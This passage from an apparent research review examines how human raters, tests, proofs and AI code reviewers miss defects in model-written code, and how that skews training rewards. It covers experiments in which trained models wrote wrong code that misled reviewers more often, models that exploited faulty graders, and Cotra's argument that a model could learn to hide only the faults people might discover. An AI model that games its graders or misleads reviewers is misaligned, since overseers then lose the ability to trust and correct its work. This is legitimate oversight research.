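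Training made the model's programs hardly more likely to be correct, but ten students with up to ten minutes per program approved 14 percentage points more of them. The share of wrong programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%. The wrong programs had become more tangled and had fewer helper functions, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because the students spent slightly longer on each program than before. A model trained on all the available tests did become more accurate and misled people far less often.

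In the experiment, the model learned to write programs that handle simple cases, which are what people check. Nothing suggests that it had any notion of a student. The result supports the claim that training can produce faults people overlook, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would learn to seek approval.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found no such effect under similar conditions. Zhang trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, repeating the comparison with five random seeds. Zhang rewarded one copy for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. The weaker tests raised the average reward during training by 8.4 points. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the weaker tests and failed the stronger ones, and judged 48% truly wrong. Yet on new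 tasks the two copies differed by only 0.2 points, and the share of false approvals didn't grow during training. Two other families of small models gave broadly similar results.

The number of tests can't explain the difference, since both graders ran only two or three per problem. Wen's group used harder problems and picked the easiest tests for each, so a program that handled only simple cases could earn a lot of reward. In Zhang's largest group of false approvals, all 55 wrong programs were different, and models were already making the same mistakes before training. If each task rewards a different mistake, the model has no general habit to learn. Hiding errors or leaving out checks would earn rewards on many tasks, so training seems more likely to strengthen those habits than a mistake specific to one program. But Zhang measured correctness and didn't ask people to review the code, so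 the study could have missed a change in how visible the faults were.

A habit also has to be common enough to spread. The equation from Rad and colleagues includes the term p²(1 − p)², where p is the share of attempts that show the habit. If a rewarded habit followed this equation, it would spread about 640 times more slowly at 1% of attempts than at 50%. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers built eight biases into AI judges. Models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps, but never learned to exploit the other two.

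That evidence comes from automatic graders, and Gupta and Joshi's review mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and none trained agents on long tasks with imperfect graders. It is therefore uncertain how strongly reviewers' blind spots affect today's largest models.

### How often a miss has to recur

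A reward model can multiply the effect of even a rare miss by human raters. If, in a few hundred comparisons, raters consistently prefer programs that hide their errors, the reward model may go on to reward the same behavior in hundreds of thousands of attempts.

Accurate grading on other tasks counteracts this. In the example of the two habits, hiding errors earns 0.0675 more than the better habit when reviewers decide the reward, while the better habit would earn 0.05 more under a perfect grader. The better habit earns more overall if perfect grading decides more than 57% of the rewards.

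Egashira and colleagues tested a mixture like this by using the accurate grader at regular intervals. When the faulty grader alone would have made training stall, using the accurate one for one step in ten mostly prevented the problem. When the faulty grader alone would have made training collapse, one step in ten wasn't enough, but one in two was. In most cases the models kept the behaviour that triggered the faulty grader and learned to combine it with correct work. Occasional careful review may therefore keep a model improving but leave in place the behaviour that exploits ordinary reviewers.

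### Correcting rewards later

Some missed defects are found after the reviewer has approved the code, and the developer can then penalise similar code in further training. Suppose the developer discovers the same share of false approvals for both habits and changes the reward for each discovered one from 1 to 0. Hiding errors stops being advantageous once that share reaches 59%. If the developer changes the reward to −1 instead, discovering 29% is enough, so a heavy penalty can partly compensate for a low discovery rate.

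But defects that are hard to see in review are often hard to find later. If the developer discovers 80% of the false approvals for programs that stop but only 30% for programs that hide their errors, and changes those rewards to 0, the averages become 0.677 and 0.74, so hiding errors still earns more. The developer also has to trace each defect back to the attempt that caused it, which is difficult even in ordinary software projects.

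In the *Appendices*, Cotra makes the stronger claim that a model which understands its training would learn from later penalties to avoid only what people might eventually discover. If a model has merely picked up a bad habit, penalties should weaken the habit wherever people can find the faults it causes, but penalizing the kind of model Cotra describes could also make its remaining faults harder to find. In both cases, developers would at first discover fewer defects.

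## Measured errors when people rate machine-written code

Missed defects distort rewards to a degree that depends on how often raters are wrong and whether they tend to make the same errors. Few experiments measure this directly, because they require realistic raters, model-written code, and independent knowledge of its defects. The best-known ones, from 2024, measured how people handled the mistakes of models that are now obsolete. Today's models may make mistakes that are harder or easier to see.

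### Paid reviewers and inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. They wrote critiques, which are sets of comments that each point to a passage in the code. ChatGPT also wrote critiques, as did CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained for the purpose.

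Contractors also supplied the seeded defects by editing ChatGPT's answers to introduce subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They were then supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. Other contractors then read the critiques without knowing who wrote them, and scored whether each mentioned the bug.

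CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Only CriticGPT had been trained on bugs of this kind, so that training can't explain the whole gap. The rule that bugs had to fool an AI critic should also have made the test harder for the models.

McAleese and colleagues looked at the contractors' critiques and suggested three reasons why they caught fewer bugs than the models, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the particular library or subject, and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. A longer list of suspicions is more likely to include the right one. In the training data, the models' critiques averaged about 310 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with 126 for people's. The models also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial objections much more often. Part of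 the gap may therefore come from how readily people report a suspicion, and contractors who had to list every doubt might have caught more.

Haste is a less likely explanation. The programs in the training data averaged between 313 and 396 tokens, or 30 to 40 lines at about ten tokens a line. Spending fifty minutes on 40 lines works out to 48 lines an hour, including the time to write the critique. That is about a quarter of the speed at which Kemerer and Paulk's developers caught just over half of their own defects.

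Inserted bugs differ from a model's natural errors because someone designed them to escape notice. For comparison, the researchers also used bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that a rater had pointed out during ordinary training work. These natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, as one would expect of bugs that a person had already found. The models' advantage was also smaller on them. Raters preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on natural ones.

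Neither set includes natural errors that every rater missed, so the contractors could have caught a smaller share of all natural errors than of the errors in either set.

Contractors wrote better critiques when they started from one written by CriticGPT. Raters preferred these critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, and the critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. However, contractors added their own comments less often than they kept or deleted CriticGPT's, so they may still have missed much of what it missed.

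### Answers rated "flawless"

In another test, McAleese and colleagues took a large part of ChatGPT's training data and ran CriticGPT on the answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem was real and serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

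Most of the answers weren't code, so neither figure is an error rate for rating programs. The two figures may also describe different groups of answers, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. If it flagged a quarter of all answers, the problems it exposed would affect 6% of them, no more than second raters found by themselves. If it flagged most of them, the first raters missed several times as many problems as second raters found. Some contractors may also have accepted incorrect criticisms.

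A further experiment more closely resembled how human preferences are turned into rewards. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and AI critiques made no significant difference. Raters who could run the programs would presumably have done better, at least when they thought of a test that only the correct solution would pass.

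### Verdicts before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured how often students misjudged programs written by a small model, before and after the model was trained on two easy tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that students approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The researchers hired 20 people, gave each of them ten practice programs, and dropped those who were careless or seemed to be submitting ChatGPT's answers. The remaining students earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. Even so, almost a third of their verdicts were wrong before the training, and afterwards they did only slightly better than chance.

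The rise in errors almost exactly matches the rise in approvals, which shows where the extra approvals went. Let x be the extra approvals of wrong programs and y the extra approvals of correct ones, both as percentages of all programs. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, as it nearly did,

x + y = 14.3 (the rise in approval)

x − y = 14.4 (the rise in error)

so x is about 14.35 and y is about zero. Nearly all the additional approvals were false.

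The error rate rose for nine of the ten students, but with so few people the increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The false approval rates are based on about a hundred problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

The students' verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with whether a program was correct, and more strongly with whether it passed the two easiest tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote.

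The training also removed some warning signs. Students often looked first for lines that might read past the end of a list, a common mistake, and the trained model wrote fewer such lines. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, but its structure was clear enough for a student to see that it left out a condition. The trained model's program for the same problem passed only 33%, but it was so tangled that the student relied on three tests of their own, and the program passed all three.

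### The challenge to Wen's experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup may have caused much of this. On the programming task, the setup cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, so about a third of them were incomplete. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. A model might learn to write dense code to fit that limit, which would make its programs harder for people to read.

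The faults were worse in a separate part of the study, in which models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. The setup cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question, and the reward model saw none of the story. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of this training with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original.

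The researchers also tried the newer setup with the shortened stories. The model learned little, but the earlier pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's group regards limited information as a realistic part of human evaluation. Raters often don't have time to read everything, so this is a fair reason to give the reward model less information than it should have, but a weaker reason to withhold most of the story from the model answering the question.

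The critics neither repeated the human study nor retrained the programming model, so the students' measured error rates still hold. The 31.3% rate comes from programs the model wrote before the disputed training, so the dispute doesn't affect it. The 47.9% rate still measures how often those students erred on the programs they saw, whatever made the programs misleading.

The cause is less certain. The model that Wen and colleagues trained on all the tests misled people far less often. That model probably had the same length limit, and if so, the limit can't explain the whole effect, though it may have worsened the effect of weak tests. The claim that ordinary RLHF leads to this outcome has lost the most support. The programming experiment never fully tested that claim, since it used easy tests in place of a reward model trained on human ratings.

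### Choosing between two sound patches

Raters also have to choose when both programs work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws in Java projects and asked them to choose between two patches for each. GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, but the researchers didn't tell the participants this. All the patches passed the relevant tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that each fixed its flaw without changing anything else. The experiment therefore measures preferences rather than errors.

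The researchers discarded 26 sets of answers because the participants had failed at least five of eight simple attention checks, such as one asking how many methods the patched code contained. They kept answers from 93 people, who made 372 choices. Participants rated each patch on six criteria before choosing, and four of these ratings predicted the choice. The table shows how the choice changed when one patch scored one point higher than the other on a five-point scale and the patches were otherwise equal.

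| Rating that was one point higher | Odds of choosing that patch multiplied by | An even chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| It preserves what the code already does | 2.6 | 73% |
| I understand how it removes the flaw | 2.5 | 72% |
| It removes the flaw | 2.1 | 67% |
| It needs no further changes | 1.9 | 65% |

Understanding how a fix worked seems to have mattered to raters at least as much as believing that it worked. That is reasonable for someone who will have to maintain the code. But if raters apply the same preference when one patch is faulty, they could choose a well-explained faulty patch over a sound one that is harder to follow, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn to favour explanation. However, the same people rated the patches and chose between them within minutes, so someone who liked a patch may have scored it higher on everything.

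In their written explanations, participants mentioned security in 45% of cases and ease of understanding in 36%. In the examples the researchers describe, participants who noticed a conflict between the two chose the patch that seemed more secure. Professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations, and students in 49%. The researchers suggest that professionals may have taken correctness for granted because the patches had passed their tests. That assumption would be harmless in this study, but a patch with a silent defect would also have passed the tests.

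After each choice, the researchers told participants, falsely, that a person had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them choose again. Those who believed they had picked the AI's patch switched 17.2% of the time, compared with 6.5% of those who believed they had picked the person's. If 6.5% is roughly how often people change their minds regardless of the label, the label accounts for about 11 switches in every 100 choices.

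The whole difference came from students. Professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases whichever label they saw, which is too few to rule out a bias. Most participants didn't mention authorship when explaining their final choice, and it went unmentioned in 25 of the 44 switches. Asking raters whether the author's identity influenced them may therefore miss some of its effect.

This bias should mostly cancel out when raters compare two answers from the same model, because they know an AI wrote both. It could distort ratings when they compare a model's program with one they believe a person wrote.

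### How often expert raters agree

When nobody knows for certain whether a program is correct, researchers often measure agreement between raters instead of error. They usually report kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters each approve half of all patches, they would agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.31 means they agree on about 66%.

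Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, found that figure among three members of their own team at Google. The three judged 52 AI-written patches for five bugs. Every patch made the failing test pass, and the raters had the bug report and a known correct fix. Each rater first wrote a rubric listing what a valid fix must do, and later judged the same patches with a colleague's rubric.

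| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Three raters, each using their own rubric | 0.31 |
| One rater using two different rubrics | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two raters using the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |
| Three new raters sharing an improved rubric | 0.66 |

Giving a rater a different rubric changed the verdicts almost as much as switching raters. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what a valid fix should do, including whether it could make unnecessary changes, though raters also sometimes misunderstood the code.

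If half the patches are valid, and each rater independently gets a share e of both the valid and the invalid ones wrong, then

kappa = (1 − 2e)²

A kappa of 0.31 would then mean each rater is wrong about 22% of the time, and 0.66 would mean about 9%. These error rates are probably underestimates, because raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

Raters missed requirements even when a rubric listed them. In a larger set of 115 patches, three raters with a shared rubric for each bug agreed unanimously on 70%. Fifteen of the 34 disputes arose because someone overlooked or failed to apply a requirement written in the rubric. Only two were about whether the code worked correctly. After discussion, the raters judged 71 of the 115 patches invalid, although all of them made the failing test pass.

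A shared rubric can also make raters agree on a wrong answer. If the rubric leaves out a requirement, everyone who follows it will approve patches that break that requirement, and kappa may rise. The team at Google had a correct fix to consult when writing its rubrics, but raters of new work often won't have one.

In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), raters judged whether patches from two AI tools fixed the underlying cause of a bug. They agreed 81% of the time for one tool and 86% for the other. Most of the patches did fix the cause, so raters would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.57 and 0.62. *Trace2Eval* (2026), which rates coding agents on tasks from real use, reports a kappa of 0.62 between two annotators for code execution, one of its criteria. The annotators' agreement with the final reference labels was higher, at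 0.76, but those labels came from settling human disagreements, so this figure probably overstates their accuracy.

Agreement was far lower in *VeeReview* (2026), where raters assessed whether pull requests by agents and by people included suitable checks for what they built. The researchers had set a minimum kappa of 0.61 in advance, but the raters reached 0.154. In the main comparison, agents' pull requests came out anywhere from 2 percentage points ahead of people's to 19 points behind, depending on which set of human labels the researchers used.

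Developers are also inconsistent when they rate patches from automated program repair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an older study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 machine-made patches, with five developers judging each patch. All five agreed on 62% of the patches. The figure at Google was 70%, but with three raters, who are more likely to be unanimous than five. If each rater errs independently, both figures imply an error rate of about one in ten.

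Raters' errors are correlated, as results from Wen and colleagues show. Their students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the true answers. If the students had made unrelated mistakes, the correlation between two students' verdicts would have been the square of that, about 0.24, but it was 0.63. The students evidently misjudged many of the same programs, so a majority vote among them would have removed fewer errors than their individual error rates suggest.

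Inconsistent ratings can also make a trained model worse. The contractors in the CriticGPT study agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned a known bug, but often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on comparisons without a known bug, the critics performed much worse. The researchers suspect the raters' disagreements produced a poor reward model.

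### The length of the code

All the experiments that measured raters' errors or preferences used short pieces of code. The line counts in the first two rows again assume about ten tokens per line.

| Study | Code for each judgement | Time for each judgement |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | 30 to 40 lines on average | About 50 minutes |
| Wen and colleagues | At most about 40 lines | About 9 minutes |
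| Iannone and colleagues | Two patches of 18 to 83 changed lines each | About 17 minutes, including the questionnaire |

The patches in the third study each changed a single file, and the code in the CriticGPT study came without any surrounding project. None of these raters had to find a defect spread across several files. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their setting doesn't represent the agents they expected to come later.

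Giving raters of large programs as much time per line would also be very expensive. At the CriticGPT contractors' pace of about 48 lines an hour, one person would need more than 200 hours to rate a 10,000-line program and more than 400 to compare two attempts. Raters of such programs will have to read much faster, look at only a small part of the code, or judge the program by running it.

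## What tests and AI reviewers can do for the human judge

If nobody can reliably rate a 10,000-line program, developers can base training rewards on tests and AI reviews instead of human ratings. Many coding agents already train on test results, and an AI reviewer can read the whole program in minutes. The defects that people overlook might then have little effect on training.

This objection is partly right. Fatigue, tidy code and friendly comments don't bias a test. But people still decide, directly or through the code they accept, what the tests check and how to check that an AI grader is accurate. They can make the same mistakes in those decisions as in a rating, and each mistake affects many more rewards than a mistaken rating would.

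### What a passing test suite establishes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how tests grade solutions in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Each problem comes from a report that a project has already resolved. One set of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is correctly fixed. Another set passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, which catches solutions that break something else. The model sees the problem description and the old code but not the tests, and its solution has to pass all of them.

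Passing tests show only that the program gives the expected results on the tested inputs, and both the inputs and the expected results depend on whoever wrote and checked the tests.

A gap in a test suite can do more harm than a rater's oversight. Participants in the gym experiment fixed 39% of the silent defects. If raters caught such defects at that rate, a model that wrote them would still lose some reward. If no test exposes a defect, code containing it earns full reward on every attempt, so training never discourages it. Once someone notices the gap, though, a single new test closes it for all later attempts, while a reviewer who has learned to look for the defect may still miss it.

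### Faulty tests that experts had approved

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 SWE-bench problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, with three engineers checking each problem. The 500 problems that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited 138 of them that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

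In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

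OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% isn't a rate for the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, which means the original screening missed faults in at least 16% of the 500.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 problems. AI agents and a researcher examined these and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers, working five to a problem, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

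Tests that check too little produce false approvals, and an audit that starts from failed attempts is poorly suited to finding such tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for them directly. It added tests for code that the existing tests didn't exercise, then generated plausible but incorrect solutions and added tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing SWE-bench Verified solutions from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

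Stronger tests can have the opposite fault and reject correct fixes. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Yu's team checked all 500 problems and found 53 where their new tests depended on details of the official fix. They repaired or removed those tests before the main evaluation. Any such tests they missed would make the 19.78% figure too high.

These benchmarks measure models, and companies rarely publish the tests they use for training. But the Qwen Team builds training tasks from merged pull requests in much the same way and found similar faults. Tests that leave out half of a requested feature reward incomplete work, so they would probably do more harm in training than tests that require an arbitrary function name.

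### What maintainers think of code that passes

Even sound tests leave out much of what people want from code. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this gap by asking four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

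The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. METR therefore divided their acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so that a model as good as the human fixes would score 100%. After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or about 40% of those that passed.

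Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure. The maintainers said others broke code elsewhere or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had apparently missed functional defects. But the maintainers couldn't run the tests, so they may have been wrong in some cases. The comparison with people is unfair to the models because each model had one attempt, while the human fixes had usually been through a round of review.

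Failing the tests seemed to be a more reliable signal than passing them. Maintainers reviewed some failing patches, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a patch for only one of those problems. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that OpenAI's audit found a high rate of unfair tests largely because it focused on problems that a model kept failing.

### What the 68% says about human verdicts

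If all 47 human fixes were good, the maintainers wrongly rejected about a third of them. But some rejections may have been right, because standards may have risen since the projects merged the fixes, and the original reviewers may have missed defects in a few of them. The maintainers also rated about 85% of the fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so at least half of the fixes they rejected were that close. One expert's yes or no is therefore a poor reward for code near the threshold, even when experts largely agree about how good the code is.

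The adjustment itself depends on how accurate the maintainers were. Let q be the share of passing AI patches that deserve to be merged, and m the share of the others that maintainers accept by mistake. If they accept 68% of the deserving patches, then

0.68q + m(1 − q) = 0.40

When m is zero, q is about 58%, the same as METR's adjusted result. If the maintainers accept 20% of the undeserving patches, q falls to about 41%. What is known about review suggests that m is above zero, so the tests may overstate the models' success by more than 24.2 points.

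The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 80%, which would make the adjusted gap about 16 to 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so some of that difference may reflect one person's standards.

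### Proofs and specifications

A test checks a program on one input at a time, but a proof can cover every input. To prove a program correct, someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a simple program called a proof checker verifies each step. Nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a mistake in it.

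A specification for the function that finds the items two lists have in common might have two requirements, which must hold for every pair of lists:

1. Each item in the output is smaller than the next.
2. An item is in the output exactly when it is in both inputs.

Nobody could prove that the faulty version meets the first requirement, because Python doesn't guarantee that a set comes out in order. The failed proof would expose the defect even if nobody thought to try the number 8. Requiring a proof would be even more useful for a large program, since people could read the specification and leave the code to the checker.

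But the checker can't check whether the specification is right. If the specification omits the first requirement, the faulty function meets it and has a valid proof. In the gym software, a specification that defined "overlapping" with "less than or equal to" would have required the program to merge back-to-back classes. Only someone who knows what the gym wants can say which definition is correct.

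People may not be much better at checking specifications than at checking code. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers rejected only 49% of the faulty assertions, which were small specifications of one or two lines. A faulty specification often causes the proof to fail, because a correct program can't meet it. But the proof may not reveal the fault if the program contains the same mistake, and an agent that misunderstands a request may write the same mistake into both.

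### Comment rates and complaint rates

AI reviewers can read code that has no written specification, and companies now use them on a large scale. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announces a tool that uses several agents to examine each pull request, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced the tool, and engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

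Neither figure is a detection rate. The first doesn't show how many defects the comments missed. The second covers false alarms, and only those that engineers noticed and marked. A tool that reported only the most obvious bug each month could score perfectly on it.

Anthropic reports that the tool averages 7.5 findings on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 findings per thousand lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. As with the Cisco data, large changes may have fewer defects per line, or the reviewer may miss a larger share of them.

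AI reviewers look worse when judged by how often developers use their suggestions. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. These rates don't measure detection either, because a developer can turn down a suggestion that correctly identifies a defect if the defect is trivial or another fix is better.

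### How many known defects AI reviewers find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers detect bugs. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these before merging, and the other half were found later. The researchers gave AI reviewers the buggy version of each change without telling them it contained a bug.

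The best AI reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in one of its five most serious comments 71.9% of the time. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that human review had let through. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% overall.

The human reviewers scored 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. The study didn't count false alarms. Opus 5 made about six comments on each change, and it is unknown how many of the comments that didn't identify a known bug were worth reading.

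AI reviewers had trouble with much the same code as people do. A bug with a 50% chance of being found in a change of average length had about a 37% chance in a change one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale). Bugs visible in the changed lines had 2.6 times the odds of being found. In two very large private codebases, where fewer than a quarter of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, the AI reviewers' detection rates fell by up to 25.5%. The models may also have done better on the open-source projects because they had seen some of the later fixes in training.

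### Patches that look right and pass

An AI reviewer is most useful as a check on tests if it can find the defects they miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The researchers classed 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger tests by Yu and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three levels of effort and could run the code.

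Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. Haiku 5.5 at low effort accepted 43 of the wrong patches. If one in six incoming patches is wrong, review by Opus 5.5 at high effort would reduce the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%. Two of the researchers work for a company whose software uses AI review to approve code, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad.

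The result depends heavily on what counts as wrong. Afterwards, the researchers had a model judge whether each problem description required the behaviour that the patch got wrong. The table shows Opus 5.5's results at high effort.

| Does the description require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 |
| No test failed, but a reading of the code showed a defect | 3 | 0 |

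If the 32 patches in the third row are acceptable, Opus 5.5 accepted 8 of 23 wrong patches, or 35%. No person checked the model's judgements, and Shen and colleagues say they can't tell whether the reviewers missed real defects or were right to pass code that did all that the description asked.

Across all settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch still described its defect in their written comments. A developer who reads the comments could act on those defects, but a training run that uses only the verdicts would reward the patches in full.

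Mislabeled programs can also make an AI reviewer look worse than it is. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated an earlier experiment and found that the experiment's published checking code never ran the assertions for one of the benchmarks. New test inputs exposed defects in 79 programs that an audit of the labels had passed. With the labels corrected, the reviewers' false rejection rate was 3.7% when they gave only a verdict and 5.9% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix.

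### Blind spots that models share

Zietsman (2026) argues that AI models are likely to miss the same defects because they learn from similar data, and that a reviewer without a specification can only compare the code with itself.

Three small experiments, each with five planted bugs, give this some support. In the first, Claude reviewed code with textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, and found all of them every time. In the second, the code broke conventions of particular professions, and Claude never caught the bug that used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two dates. Zietsman had to rewrite the code's comments before that run because they stated the correct rule, which had let the reviewer check the code against them.

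The third experiment used four AI reviewers. Each reviewed every function five times, and the table shows how often it found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which diagnosis codes can come first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
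| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and OpenAI's Codex each missed two of the five bugs, and they missed the same two, or 40%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss a given bug about 16% of the time. Asking the same model again rarely helped. Claude stated in all five runs that the swapped fuel reserves were correct. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat 20 reviews, it gave the same verdict every time.

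Five bugs are far too few to estimate how often models miss the same bugs, and Zietsman deliberately chose obscure rules. Because the bugs were planted, the experiments also don't show that a model would write them, which they would need to show to establish that the model writing the code and the model reviewing it share a blind spot. Scenarios that stated the expected result caught every bug, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were.

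Training could create such blind spots even if there were none at first. As with human raters, rewards from an AI reviewer could teach a model to produce more of the kinds of defect that the reviewer misses. Later checks by the same reviewer would miss many of them too. A different reviewer, or a person who reads a sample of the code, has a better chance of finding them.

### People who read AI comments

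If people and AI reviewers miss different defects, they should find more together. In Yang and colleagues' sample, people had caught half of the bugs and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the rest, so their combined rate would be 82.1%. But those people had reviewed the code without the AI's comments, and seeing them might have changed how they read it.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether starting from an AI review helps developers find defects. The 29 developers had a median of ten years' programming experience. The developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines containing planted defects, most of which affected maintainability. They reviewed some programs alone and others starting from a review by GPT-4. In both cases, they identified a median of 50% of the planted defects in their final reviews.

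The AI reviews had already listed 42% of the planted defects on average. A developer who kept all of those and found half of the rest would have reached 71%. The developers evidently found few defects that were missing from the AI reviews. They kept 89% of the AI's findings and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Developers who worked without an AI review commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from one. The AI reviews led to more comments about minor problems, but they saved no time and left the developers no more confident.

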